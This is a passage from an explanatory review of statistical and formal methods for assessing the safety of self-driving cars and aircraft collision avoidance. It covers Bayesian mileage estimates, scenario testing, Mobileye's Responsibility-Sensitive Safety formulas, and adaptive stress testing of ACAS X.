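If someone dies during the test, the least favourable prior changes to put the 90% at the lower limit of 10⁻¹⁵, because a car that good would almost never kill anyone, and the death is then strong evidence that the car is one of the bad ones. With the same beliefs as before, the assessor would need a total of about 1.6 billion miles to reach 95% confidence in the human benchmark, compared with 435 million in the classical calculation for one death. The larger figure depends on the lower limit, which hardly mattered before the death. With a limit of 10⁻¹² it drops to about 920 million miles, and with a limit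 of zero no distance would be enough.

### New software and new cities

Zhao and colleagues extend the method to a car that changes during testing or moves to another city. The assessor also states a confidence φ that the new version or city is no more dangerous than the old one.

Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for 95% confidence. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, all those miles count for the new version too, and it needs no more testing. If the assessor is only 99% sure, the new version has to drive another 19 million miles without a death, which would take the fleet of 100 cars about ten months. A developer who releases an update every month would always release the next one before the fleet had finished those miles.

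With φ at 80%, the new version needs about 170 million miles, more than twice the 69 million that the old one needed. The old version's figure depended on a 90% belief that it had met its design goal. The assessor has stated no such belief about the new version, only that it is probably no worse than the old one, so the higher figure doesn't show that the assessor would do better to ignore the old version and start again.

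A longer record for the old version at first raises confidence in the new one, but eventually starts to lower it. Once the old version looks almost perfect, the new version can easily be worse, so the small doubt about the update becomes the main reason for concern.

### Logs that leave out the kind of failure

An assessment also depends on how much detail the test records contain. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that checks each manoeuvre the car is about to make and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly (a false alarm) or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre (a miss). A log may record that the monitor failed without recording which of the two failures occurred.

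In their example, the assessor is 90% sure that the monitor fails less often than about once in nine billion decisions, and wants 95% confidence in a looser limit. Not knowing the kind of failure makes no difference until the monitor fails, but it can matter a great deal after one failure. Suppose the monitor fails after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who doesn't know the kind of failure would ask for roughly 10 billion more correct decisions to restore the earlier confidence. An assessor who does know, and who assumes that each kind has a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁵, would ask for about 10 trillion.

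Better records, which separate misses from false alarms, lead to a harsher verdict. Under the least favourable prior, a good monitor might raise false alarms but almost never miss a danger, so a single miss suggests that the monitor is a bad one. An assessor who can't tell a miss from a false alarm can't draw that conclusion. If an assessor who can tell them apart sets a minimum only for the two kinds of failure combined, a good monitor might never miss, so no amount of further testing restores confidence after one miss.

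The method is therefore conservative only about the evidence the assessor supplies. To stay conservative with an incomplete log, an assessor can repeat the calculation for every possible mix of failures and keep the lowest confidence. If two failures are unlabelled, the possible mixes are two misses, two false alarms, or one of each. The numbers are for single decisions by one component, and Salako and Muhammad don't convert them into crashes per mile. They also find that if the assessor doubts that successive decisions are independent, confidence rises at first but eventually falls as the clean run grows longer, because a bad monitor can also have a long clean run if conditions stay easy.

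### Staging the dangerous situations

In scenario-based testing, testers stage rare dangers in a simulator or on a closed track instead of waiting for them to occur on the road. They usually start with a description in words, such as a car cutting in from the left. Engineers turn the description into ranges of speeds and distances, then choose exact values for each run. Manufacturers prefer this method mainly because driving hundreds of millions of miles is expensive and dangerous.

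In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) argue for staged tests. They say that driving on public roads is necessary, but that nothing unusual happens for long periods and it covers rare and complicated incidents poorly. A staged test is short, the tester controls the other vehicles, and the result can help show what caused a failure and who was responsible.

They also set conditions that many existing tests don't meet. If another car swerves in so close that no braking could prevent a collision, testers learn nothing about the autopilot from its failure. A test can also be too easy, as when a car reaches a green light at a steady speed and will pass whether it is careful or reckless. Passing one scenario is also weaker evidence about similar ones than testers tend to assume. They usually expect an autopilot that copes with a hard version of a situation to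 cope with easier ones, and one that can complete a manoeuvre from the start to complete it from any point along the way, but most of the eight open autopilots that Li and colleagues tested didn't behave this consistently.

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, raise a more basic objection. The failure rate of a car in service is

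θ = θ₁·Op₁ + θ₂·Op₂ + … + θₙ·Opₙ

where θ now stands for the probability of failure in a randomly chosen situation, θᵢ is the probability of failure in scenario i, and Opᵢ is how often that scenario occurs in real driving. Staged tests can measure the θᵢ, but without the Opᵢ there is no way to add them up. Suppose a car fails in 2% of staged cut-ins and 10% of staged encounters with a driver on the wrong side of the road. If cut-ins happen once in 1,000 trips and wrong-way drivers appear once in a million, the two together cause about two failures in 100,000 trips, nearly all of them from cut-ins. If wrong-way drivers appear once in 10,000 trips, the total is three in 100,000, and they cause a third of it. The test results are the same in both cases.

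Without a failure rate, testers don't know how much risk remains or when they can stop. Many use coverage instead, which measures the share of possible situations they have tested. But a car tested in every situation can still have an unacceptable failure rate, because coverage doesn't account for how often each situation occurs.

Staged tests also don't always find more of the faults that matter. Zhao and colleagues compare staged tests with situations drawn at random from real driving, for a car with a single fault that engineers repair once a test reveals it. Suppose testers run each of 100 scenarios ten times, and the fault makes the car fail in 10% of the runs of one scenario. They have a 65% chance of finding it. If that scenario makes up 0.1% of real driving, 1,000 random situations would have only a 10% chance of revealing the fault. If it makes up 10% of real driving, 1,000 random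 situations would almost always reveal the fault, and most of the staged runs would be wasted on scenarios where nothing is wrong.

The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Li and colleagues don't claim that critical scenarios yield a failure rate, and they conclude that current methods can't strongly guarantee an autopilot's essential properties. The 2025 paper describes its statistics as an addition to scenario testing, which remains useful for finding faults. Scenario testing can measure risk only if testers know how often the scenarios occur, or if they sample dangerous events more often and correct for the oversampling, as a later section describes.

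Testing in simulation also depends on whether the simulator is accurate enough. Zhao and colleagues propose comparing its failure rates with those from real driving. In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road situations and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones. They require a 95% chance that the two rates are within two percentage points of each other, and the simulator fails because the chance is only 83%. An improved simulator passes, and testers use it for another 50,000 runs. Allowing for the simulator's possible error, they can say with 90% confidence that the real near-miss rate is between 0.7% and 5.0%. But the 500 road situations alone give a range of 1.8% to 5.0% at 95% confidence, so the simulated runs add almost nothing. A tolerance of two percentage points is also far too wide for events as rare as deaths.

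Wiesbrock tries to supply the missing frequencies. The tester lists everything that can occur where the system operates, such as weather, signals and obstacles, and states how often each occurs and how they depend on one another. For instance, summer days are usually warmer than winter ones. An algorithm then calculates how often each combination should occur and draws test cases in those proportions. His worked example is an automatic train. Zhao and colleagues point out that on public roads the frequencies keep changing because of new roads and roadworks.

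## Mobileye's rules for deciding who caused a crash

Developers update a self-driving car's software long before any fleet could finish the test mileages in the previous section. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye conclude that mileage is the wrong kind of evidence about how a car makes decisions. They instead propose formulas for careful driving, which they call Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The researchers set out to prove that a car following these formulas will never cause a crash, though it can still be in one.

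### Thirty billion miles for each version

Their case against mileage starts from a lemma. If a system fails with probability p per trial, and p is below 0.1, a test of 1/p trials has a probability of at least e^(−2), or about 14%, of showing no failure. The proof is short. For p this small, 1 − p is at least e^(−2p), and therefore

(1 − p)^(1/p) ≥ e^(−2)

The true probability is higher than this bound. For small p the left side is close to e^(−1), so the system passes about 37% of the time. A tester who sees no failure in 1/p trials therefore can't tell the system from one that never fails.

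Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human death rate at one per million hours of driving, and assume that the public will accept machines only if they are a thousand times safer. That makes their target 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, the same as for critical aircraft systems. A test long enough to expect one death at that rate would take a billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour. In *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018) calculate that 1,000 employees driving day and night would need 114 years.

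Even a billion hours of driving without a death would give only 63% confidence. Reaching the usual 95% would take three billion hours, or 90 billion miles, without a death.

The factor of a thousand is a judgement about public opinion. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale* adds a commercial reason: a large fleet ten times safer than human drivers would still have an accident every day, while one a thousand times safer would have an accident every three months. The starting rate of one death per million hours is also debatable. At 30 miles per hour, it is about three times the human rate that Kalra and Paddock use in their RAND study, so the target is about 330 times stricter than their rate, not 1,000.

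Updates make the problem worse. Engineers can record sensor data once and run each new version of the sensing software on the same recordings. They can't do this with the planning software, because other drivers react to what the car does. If a new version pulls out earlier at junctions, the old recordings don't show how the approaching drivers would have responded. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore say that changing a single line of the planning software restarts the count of test miles. This is stricter than the Bayesian method of Zhao and colleagues, which gives a new version some credit for the old one's miles. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also doubt that simulated miles could replace real ones, an objection discussed in a later section.

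### Careful driving as a set of formulas

A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, surrounded by other cars, can't escape if one of them swerves into it. It can rule out such a crash only by staying off the road. Human drivers face the same problem, and the law requires them only to take "reasonable care" towards others, a principle known as the duty of care. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is an attempt to express that duty in mathematics.

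Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set three goals for it. The formulas should agree with human judgement about who is at fault. They should let the car drive assertively enough not to block traffic. And engineers should be able to prove that a car follows them. The formulas express five rules:

1. Don't hit another car from behind.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Having the right of way is not a licence to take it.
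4. Be careful where you can't see far.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.

Under the third rule, for example, a car with a green light still has to brake for one that is stuck in the junction.

The formulas define a safe distance between two cars, both along the road and sideways. A distance is safe if the cars could still avoid a collision after the worst behaviour that counts as reasonable under the model. A situation is dangerous when both distances are unsafe at once. For example, two cars side by side on a motorway are too close along the road, but the situation is not dangerous while the sideways distance between them is safe.

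The proper response is what each car has to do once the situation becomes dangerous, and it depends on which distance became unsafe last. If a car has come too close to the one in front, it has to brake, while the car in front must not brake harder than a set limit. If a car has drifted towards its neighbour, both have to stop moving towards each other, and a neighbour driving straight already complies. If the other car fails to respond properly, the fifth rule requires the first car to take evasive action, provided this doesn't break its obligations to anyone else.

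Under rules written before any accident, a driver, human or machine, is responsible for a crash if it did not make the proper response. The car applies the formulas to each nearby vehicle separately and obeys the strictest resulting limit, so the calculation stays manageable in heavy traffic.

### The distance to the car in front

For two cars driving in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is

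d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the response time. During that time the rear car might accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at b_min or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than b_max. The first three terms are the distance that the rear car needs to stop in the worst case, and the last is the shortest distance in which the front car might stop.

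Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The rear car takes half a second to respond, accelerating at 3 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.4 metres and reaches 21.5 metres per second before it brakes, then covers another 57.8 metres while braking. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the safe distance is about 43 metres. With a response time of one second, it is about 63 metres. Half of the extra 20 metres is the distance the rear car covers at its original speed in the additional half second, and most of the rest comes from braking from a higher speed.

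### The proof for a single lane

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues begin with cars that drive along a single lane and never reverse. They first show that the safe distance is long enough to prevent a collision. The rear car brakes more gently than the front one, so once their speeds match, the front car is slower from then on and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end. It is positive at the start, and the formula makes it positive at the end.

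The rest of the proof uses induction over time to construct a series of moments at which the situation is not dangerous, with no collision between one moment and the next.

The first is the moment when the rear car sets off. It has hit nobody while standing still, and the proper response forbids it to start in a dangerous situation. If the situation never becomes dangerous after a given moment in the series, the cars can't collide, because they have to be dangerously close before they touch. If it does become dangerous, the rear car makes the proper response, and the safe distance guarantees that it won't hit the front car while doing so. Either the gap becomes safe again, which gives the next moment in the series, or the rear car stops and waits until the gap is safe, and the next moment is when it sets off again. The same argument applies from each new moment, for as long as the cars are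 on the road.

The proof places no conditions on how the rear car drives while the gap is safe, so a neural network can choose the manoeuvres as long as a separate check enforces the proper response. After updating the network, engineers would only have to confirm that the check still works, without driving another 30 billion miles.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the argument to several lanes, junctions, pedestrians and hidden road users. They conclude that no collisions would happen if everyone followed the rules.

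### Who chooses the numbers

The safe distance depends heavily on the assumed response time and braking rates. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, cites a published set of values that includes a response time of 0.3 seconds and an acceleration of 2 m/s². The table compares this set with variations on the example above, all at 20 metres per second.

| Assumptions | Safe distance |
|---|---|
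| Response 0.5 s, acceleration 3 m/s², braking 4 and 8 m/s² | 43 m |
| As above, but the response takes 1 s | 63 m |
| As above with 0.5 s, but the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 24 m |
| As above with 0.5 s, but the front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 48 m |
| As above with 0.5 s, but the front car may stop instantly | 68 m |
| The values that Hasuo cites | 34 m |

A developer allowed to choose its own values could nearly halve the gap by promising to brake harder. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* leaves them to discussions among the industry, standards bodies and regulators. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, wants the values to follow local customs, since a normal gap in Germany may not be normal in Italy. He was writing for Intel, which then owned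 Mobileye.

Cautious values make the car hard to use in traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject one possible rule because it would require a gap of 45 metres at 30 metres per second, and they say motorway drivers often leave much less. At this speed, the values in the first row of the table require 83 metres. If both cars are assumed to brake at 10 m/s², the formula requires only 20 metres. A car can therefore fit into ordinary motorway traffic only if it is assumed to brake about as hard as the car in front.

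The front car may also brake harder than the model allows, in which case the guarantee no longer holds. If the front car in the first example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 20 metres instead of 25. A rear car that does the least the rules require then needs five more metres to stop than it has, and hits the front car at about 6 metres per second (23 km/h). The other pessimistic assumptions still provide some margin, since the rear car would have stopped in time if it had held its speed during the response time instead of accelerating.

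Under RSS the front driver is responsible for this crash because they braked harder than the limit. Few people would agree if the driver was braking for a child. The same limit applies to a self-driving car's own evasive manoeuvres, so a car capable of braking at 10 m/s² would not be allowed to brake that hard. A higher limit would avoid this, but every car would then have to leave a longer gap. If the limit were infinite, drivers would have to treat every moving car ahead as if it were parked. Weast makes the same point with a racing car, whose brakes would set the following distance for everyone.

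In 2022 the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard that lists the kinds of behaviour by other road users about which a safety model has to make assumptions, such as how hard the car in front might brake. It doesn't prescribe values for these assumptions. Hasuo considers the work on this standard a notable part of the effort to settle where a manufacturer's responsibility ends.

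### Checking the proof and the physics

The 2017 proofs were written by hand, and some were only sketches. When Roohi and colleagues restated the rules in precise mathematical terms, for a straight road with no reversing, they found several inconsistencies. In one case, the original definition failed to identify when a situation became dangerous. The original formula also assumes that each car measures the others' speeds exactly and without delay, whereas real sensors report them late and with errors. Roohi and colleagues added the delay. They then looked at nine automatic verification tools and found that none could express the problem.

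Five years later, Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, produced a machine-checked proof with KeYmaera X, a program for reasoning about software that controls moving objects. The proof relies on a condition that stays true however many times the software makes a new decision, which is that the rear car would stop behind the front one if both braked now. The proof covers motion along the road but not sideways, so it doesn't apply when one car cuts in front of another.

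Strauss and Mitsch also address the gap between a proof and a working car. They turn the verified model into Python code by steps that preserve the proof, and they generate monitors that compare the cars' real motion with the model to detect when the proof no longer applies. A monitor can detect that the car in front is braking harder than the model allows, but by then it may be too late to avoid a crash.

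Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, and colleagues objected to the formula in 2019 because a car's braking depends on slopes, bends and the grip of its tyres, which can all change while it is slowing down. Suppose the front car brakes at 8 m/s² on dry asphalt, but the rear car is on ice and can brake at only 2 m/s². The safe distance in the first example then grows from 43 metres to 101 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do allow for different values on wet or icy roads, but the car must have information about the ice before it needs to brake.

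Another objection is that the formula can miss collisions partway through braking. The proof assumes that the rear car brakes more gently than the front one, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also suggest a higher b_min for self-driving cars because they can brake better than human drivers. Suppose such a car brakes at 8 m/s² behind a lorry that can manage only 4 m/s², both at 20 m/s. The car needs less road to stop than the lorry, so the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the car takes half a second to respond and may be accelerating during that time, so it can gain 2.4 metres on the lorry before their speeds match. If the gap is shorter than that, they can collide while both are still moving. Koopman and colleagues extended the formula to cover such cases.

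### Less data for the sensors

The formulas are useful only if the car knows where everyone else is. Its sensing system can mistake a dangerous situation for a safe one (a miss) or a safe situation for a dangerous one (a ghost). Without further assumptions, showing that such errors happen less than once in a billion hours would again take billions of hours of data.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose three sensing subsystems based on different technologies, which vote on whether a situation is dangerous. Let p be the highest probability that any one of them has a miss in an hour, and suppose the same limit applies to ghosts. Let c be the factor by which two subsystems err together more often than they would if their errors were independent. A wrong vote needs at least two subsystems to make the same kind of error. There are three possible pairs and two kinds of error, so

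P(wrong vote) ≤ 6·c·p²

If c is 1, a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour requires p to be about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, or one error of each kind in 77,000 hours. The paper therefore claims that data "of the order of 10⁵ hours" would be enough. At 95% confidence, the zero-failure bound requires about 230,000 hours without an error for each subsystem, which is still 13,000 times fewer than three billion. The tests can use recordings of human driving, so engineers don't have to collect the data again after every update.

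The saving shrinks as c grows, because the hours of data that each subsystem needs grow with the square root of c. If two subsystems failed together a thousand times as often as independent ones would, as in the earlier example of programs with the same hard inputs, each would need about seven million hours.

As with flight control software, measuring joint failures directly would take at least as long as the test the method was meant to avoid, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on physical reasoning instead. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while stray metal objects confuse radar but not cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say it tends to make cameras miss objects and lidar detect objects that aren't there. These are good reasons to expect c to be small for the causes they list, but all three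 subsystems could fail on an unusual object that none has learned to recognise.

Weast proposes two subsystems, one with only cameras and the other with radar and lidar, each able to drive the car alone. If each fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours. His goal is ten million hours between failures, which he says would take 30 billion miles to test directly. But ten million hours at 30 miles per hour is 300 million miles, close to Kalra and Paddock's shortest test, so redundancy reduces the testing needed by less than he claims.

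Weast also narrows the definition of a failure. If the car overlooks an object 50 metres from the road, he doesn't count the error, because the car should respond as it would if it had seen the object. This is reasonable for a miss that changes nothing, but he treats ghosts, objects the car detects that aren't there, in a similar way. Braking for a ghost makes the ride uncomfortable, he says, but won't cause a crash as long as other drivers keep a safe distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues count a ghost as a danger, because a car that brakes hard for no reason at high speed may be hit from behind. Weast's definition leaves that crash out of the sensing system's failure rate because the driver behind was too close.

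### A blameless car and a safe one

Suppose human drivers have ten crashes per million miles and cause half of them. A self-driving car might cause none, but brake so unexpectedly that other cars run into it twelve times per million miles. That car would meet the RSS standard perfectly, even though it is in more crashes than human drivers are. The fifth rule reduces this problem by making the car compensate for other people's mistakes when it can, but it doesn't require the car to drive in a way that prevents those mistakes.

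The rules for junctions show how blame and safety can differ. If a car from a side road pulls out far enough ahead for an approaching car to stop, the approaching driver has to brake, despite having the right of way. With a response time of one second and the other values in the first example, a driver travelling at 20 metres per second needs about 88 metres to stop for a car that has barely begun to move. A self-driving car could therefore pull out 90 metres ahead. If the other driver was looking at a phone and hit it, that driver would be entirely responsible under RSS.

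Mobileye acknowledges that people would often put some of the blame on the car that pulled out. It replies that its own car is never blameless under RSS where a human would blame it, because that car always yields when someone else takes its right of way. This reply holds when Mobileye's car is on the main road, but not when it is the one pulling out.

Some crashes have no responsible party. Suppose a self-driving car follows another at a safe distance, and the car ahead swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle. The self-driving car can't stop in time and hits the stationary vehicle. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow it to assume that the car ahead was also keeping a safe distance, so it is not responsible. The driver who swerved broke the rules but wasn't in the collision, and they say it is unclear whether anyone can blame that driver for the crash. A test that counted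 only crashes for which the self-driving car was responsible would not count this one.

Hasuo points out that the argument about responsibility is less rigorous than the one about distance. A car that starts at a safe distance and makes the proper response provably won't hit the car in front, as long as the other driver stays within the assumed limits. But the five rules are in ordinary language, so no one can prove in the same sense that the car has followed them. He still thinks the rules are useful for deciding liability, and accepts that crashes will continue because other drivers will break them. A UN regulation uses a reference driver, described in a later section, to answer the separate question of whether a competent driver could have avoided a particular crash.

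### Mobileye's current method

Mobileye still judges sensing and decision-making separately. Engineers can count sensing errors and try to make them as rare as possible, because whether there was a car ahead is a matter of fact. But people can disagree about whether the car should have yielded at a junction, and the most cautious choice isn't always the best. To guard against hitting a child on a fast electric bike, a car on a residential street lined with parked cars would have to drive so slowly that it blocked traffic. Mobileye therefore asks regulators to define which risks are reasonable, and aims for "zero events" caused by the car's decisions.

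Meeting that goal depends partly on how fault is defined. If a regulator lowered the maximum braking assumed for the front car, some rear-end crashes would no longer count as the self-driving car's fault, even though the self-driving car would be following more closely.

The company no longer relies on blame alone. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) sets two requirements. The whole system must go at least as long between failures as human drivers do, and it must not take unreasonable risks, with the company stating openly which risks it considers unreasonable. Neither requirement is enough without the other. Human crash statistics include drunk and distracted drivers, so a car could match them and still drive carelessly. Failures in very rare situations would also hardly change the average, but according to Driving Vision News'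 *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025* (2025), the company argues that people expect a driver to respond properly to a baby lying in the road, however rarely that happens.

The first requirement is much weaker than the 2017 target. At one death per million hours, a fleet could show that it matches human drivers by driving three million hours, or 90 million miles, without a death. This is a thousandth of the distance needed for the earlier target, but it is still the kind of statistical test that the 2017 paper called "naive at best" as a guarantee of safety.

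Mobileye's newer designs still depend on errors being independent. *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, by Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, describes a primary system, a guardian that checks it and a fallback that can take over. If each fails with probability ε and the failures are independent, the combination fails with a probability of order ε². If the guardian tends to miss the primary system's mistakes, that probability can be closer to ε.

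## Stress tests of an aircraft collision avoidance system

Airliners already carry a separate safety system of the kind that Mobileye describes. If pilots and air traffic controllers let two aircraft come too close, an onboard computer tells the pilots to climb or descend. The established version is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) created a successor, ACAS X, to reduce collision risk and unnecessary alerts in increasingly crowded skies, and the standards body RTCA accepted it in September 2018. While ACAS X was still a prototype, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues searched for the rare encounters in which it fails (*Adaptive Stress Testing*, 2018).

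Both systems usually issue an advisory 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. An advisory might tell the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, and the system can later strengthen or reverse it. The computers on the two aircraft exchange messages so that they don't send both aircraft in the same vertical direction. The failure testers look for is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

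Such failures are rare. In random simulations of about six million encounters, TCAS allowed a near collision in 2.2 of every 10,000, and a late version of ACAS X in 1.7. Some risk will always remain, because pilots take time to respond and a system that warned of every conceivable conflict would warn them far too often.

Lee and colleagues simulated encounters between two aircraft with a statistical model of American air traffic based on radar data. The model supplies the starting positions, speeds and headings, which stay fixed throughout the search. The disturbances are the pilots' manoeuvres. Every second, the model draws a new acceleration, climb rate and turn rate for each aircraft. After a first advisory, the pilot carries on as before for five seconds and then climbs or descends exactly as instructed, while turns and airspeed remain random. The simulated sensors make no random errors.

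### Three tasks for a simulator

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks testers can do with such a simulator. Falsification means finding any sequence of disturbances that makes the system fail. Most-likely failure analysis means finding the most probable such sequence. Failure probability estimation, the subject of the next section, means adding up the probabilities of all such sequences.

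The answers can be very different. Suppose 10,001 sequences of events can end in a near collision, one with a probability of one in a million and the other 10,000 with a probability of one in ten million each. Falsification might find any of them, while most-likely failure analysis finds the one-in-a-million sequence. The total probability of failure is about one in a thousand, so preventing only the most likely sequence would reduce it by 0.1%.

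Lee and colleagues looked for the most likely failures of ACAS X because falsification alone is often too easy to be useful. A simulated aircraft can nearly always swerve into another at the last moment, and the system's designers learn very little from such a collision.

### How the search works

Adaptive stress testing is a kind of reinforcement learning in which the learner plays against the system under test. At each step it chooses the disturbances. The simulator moves the aircraft forward by one second and returns the likelihood of those disturbances, whether a near collision has occurred, and how close the aircraft have come. A reward function turns this into a score, and the learner uses the scores to choose better disturbances in later runs. The reward is

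R = R_E, if the run ends in a near collision

R = −d, if the run ends without one

R = log p(x | s), at every earlier step

where R_E is a fixed bonus, d is the distance between the aircraft at their closest point, and p(x | s) is the likelihood of disturbance x in state s. The learner tries to maximise the total for the run. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among all the near collisions, the likeliest has the highest total.

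For example, suppose an encounter lasts three steps. At each step the other pilot holds course with probability 0.9, turns gently with probability 0.09 or turns sharply with probability 0.01. Let R_E be zero.

| What the other pilot does | Probability | Sum of logarithms | Result | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns gently twice, then holds course | 0.00729 | −4.9 | Near collision | −4.9 |
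| Turns sharply twice, then holds course | 0.00009 | −9.3 | Near collision | −9.3 |
| Holds course throughout | 0.729 | −0.3 | Miss by 2,000 feet | −2,000.3 |

Both near collisions score far better than the miss. The one with gentle turns scores better than the one with sharp turns because it is 81 times as likely. The distance penalty helps guide the learner before it has found any near collision, because a miss by 1,000 feet scores better than a miss by 2,000. The bonus has to be large enough that even an unlikely near collision scores better than a likely miss.

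The FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program that hid its internal state, so the learner couldn't save an encounter halfway through and return to it. Lee and colleagues solved this by letting the learner choose seeds, the numbers that set the simulator's random number generator. Repeating a sequence of seeds reproduces the encounter exactly. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) adds that seeds are also practical because the simulator contains too many models of sensors, aircraft and pilots to control each one explicitly.

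The learner chooses the seeds by Monte Carlo tree search, a method that builds a tree of possible encounters in which each branch is a seed for the next second. From each point in the tree, it follows the branch with the highest value of

Q + c·√( ln N / n )

Q is the average score that runs have earned after taking the branch, N is the number of visits to the point, n is the number of times the search has taken the branch, and c is a constant. Most runs therefore follow branches that have scored well, but the second term grows for branches that the search has rarely taken. When a run leaves the part of the tree built so far, the search completes the encounter with random seeds and uses the result to update the averages. There are so many possible seeds that the search could try a new one every time and never identify the good ones. Another rule prevents this by limiting the number of seeds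 at each point, to about 25 after 100 visits.

### The near collisions it found

Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 simulated runs for each, and found near collisions in 18 of them. In 100 encounters between three aircraft, with 1,000 runs each, they found 25. These figures are not failure rates, because the search picks the pilots' manoeuvres instead of drawing them at random. They also ran the search and random simulation on two-aircraft encounters for the same computing time on a laptop. Random simulation found no near collisions, while the search found more the longer it ran.

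Near collisions usually had several causes, and many depended on timing. In one, ACAS X advised a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the pilot's five-second response delay, so the pilot began the climb from below the other aircraft. ACAS X reversed the advisory too late. In another encounter, one aircraft turned at about one and a half times the standard rate while the other descended fast. Some pilots manoeuvred against the advisory throughout the delay before obeying it, although ACAS X resolved most such cases.

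In other encounters, two aircraft were flying level at different altitudes when one suddenly climbed or dived towards the other just as they were about to pass. No advisory could have worked in the time left. Designers could make ACAS X intervene earlier, but it would then issue more unnecessary advisories. Lee and colleagues point out that the real system alerts pilots to nearby traffic before it issues an advisory. The simulator omits these alerts, so such manoeuvres are probably even rarer in real flights than the model predicts.

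The encounters with three aircraft exposed a clearer fault. The computers coordinate in pairs, and an aircraft that receives conflicting messages from the other two is supposed to stay level while they pass above and below it. In rare cases, all three received conflicting messages. ACAS X then instructed them all to fly at the same vertical rate, so they closed in on one another without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem.

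### Running the old system beside the new one

To find out which failures were specific to ACAS X, Lee and colleagues ran it in parallel with TCAS. Two copies of the simulator start from the same encounter and receive the same seeds, but one contains ACAS X and the other TCAS. This is a differential test, and the search now looks for disturbances that cause a near collision in only one of the copies. Its reward is

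(result with ACAS X) − (result with TCAS) + log-likelihood of the disturbances in both copies

where each result is R_E for a near collision and −d for a miss. If R_E is 1,000 and every miss is by 800 feet, the four possible outcomes score as follows, leaving out the likelihood.

| ACAS X | TCAS | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Near collision | Miss | 1,800 |
| Near collision | Near collision | 0 |
| Miss | Miss | 0 |
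| Miss | Near collision | −1,800 |

If TCAS gets the aircraft past each other safely, the near collision with ACAS X was avoidable. The search gets no reward for an encounter in which both systems fail, so it moves away from such encounters. Testers could instead search for ACAS X failures first and then replay them with TCAS, but that search would waste much of its time on encounters in which both fail.

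Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 encounters and kept the ten best-scoring runs from each. Of these 27,000 runs, 28 contained a near collision, and those 28 came from ten encounters. When the researchers swapped the two systems and looked for failures of TCAS, they found 39 near collisions from 22 encounters. Runs from the same encounter tend to be similar, so the number of encounters is the better measure. If the two systems were equally prone to such failures, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would occur by chance about one time in twenty. The result is therefore only moderate evidence that ACAS X is safer, but it agrees with random simulations.

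A failure that occurs with ACAS X but not with TCAS may result from a deliberate design choice. In one encounter, an aircraft turned while climbing at more than 80 feet per second, and TCAS prevented the near collision because it issued its advisories earlier. ACAS X waits longer, which is one way it avoids unnecessary alerts, and its designers have to weigh that benefit against a few extra failures at very high climb rates. TCAS also had problems with timing. In one head-on encounter, its advisories and reversals, combined with the pilots' delays, made the aircraft cross in altitude three times, and the third crossing was a near collision.

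If both systems fail in an encounter, a better system might still have prevented the collision, because the two may share a fault. The developers of both TCAS and ACAS X were working on the coordination problem with three aircraft, and a differential test doesn't count encounters in which both systems fail because of it. Some of the difference in outcome between the systems may also be due to chance, because once they give different advice, the aircraft are in different states and the same random seed can produce different manoeuvres.

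Differential tests are also useful after a software update, with the previous version as the baseline. According to *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025), the main obstacle to testing autonomous systems is the lack of dependable oracles, or ways of telling whether the system behaved correctly. A baseline partly makes up for this lack, because testers can look for situations that the old version handled and the new one doesn't, without first defining correct behaviour in every situation.

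### Pedestrians who walk into cars

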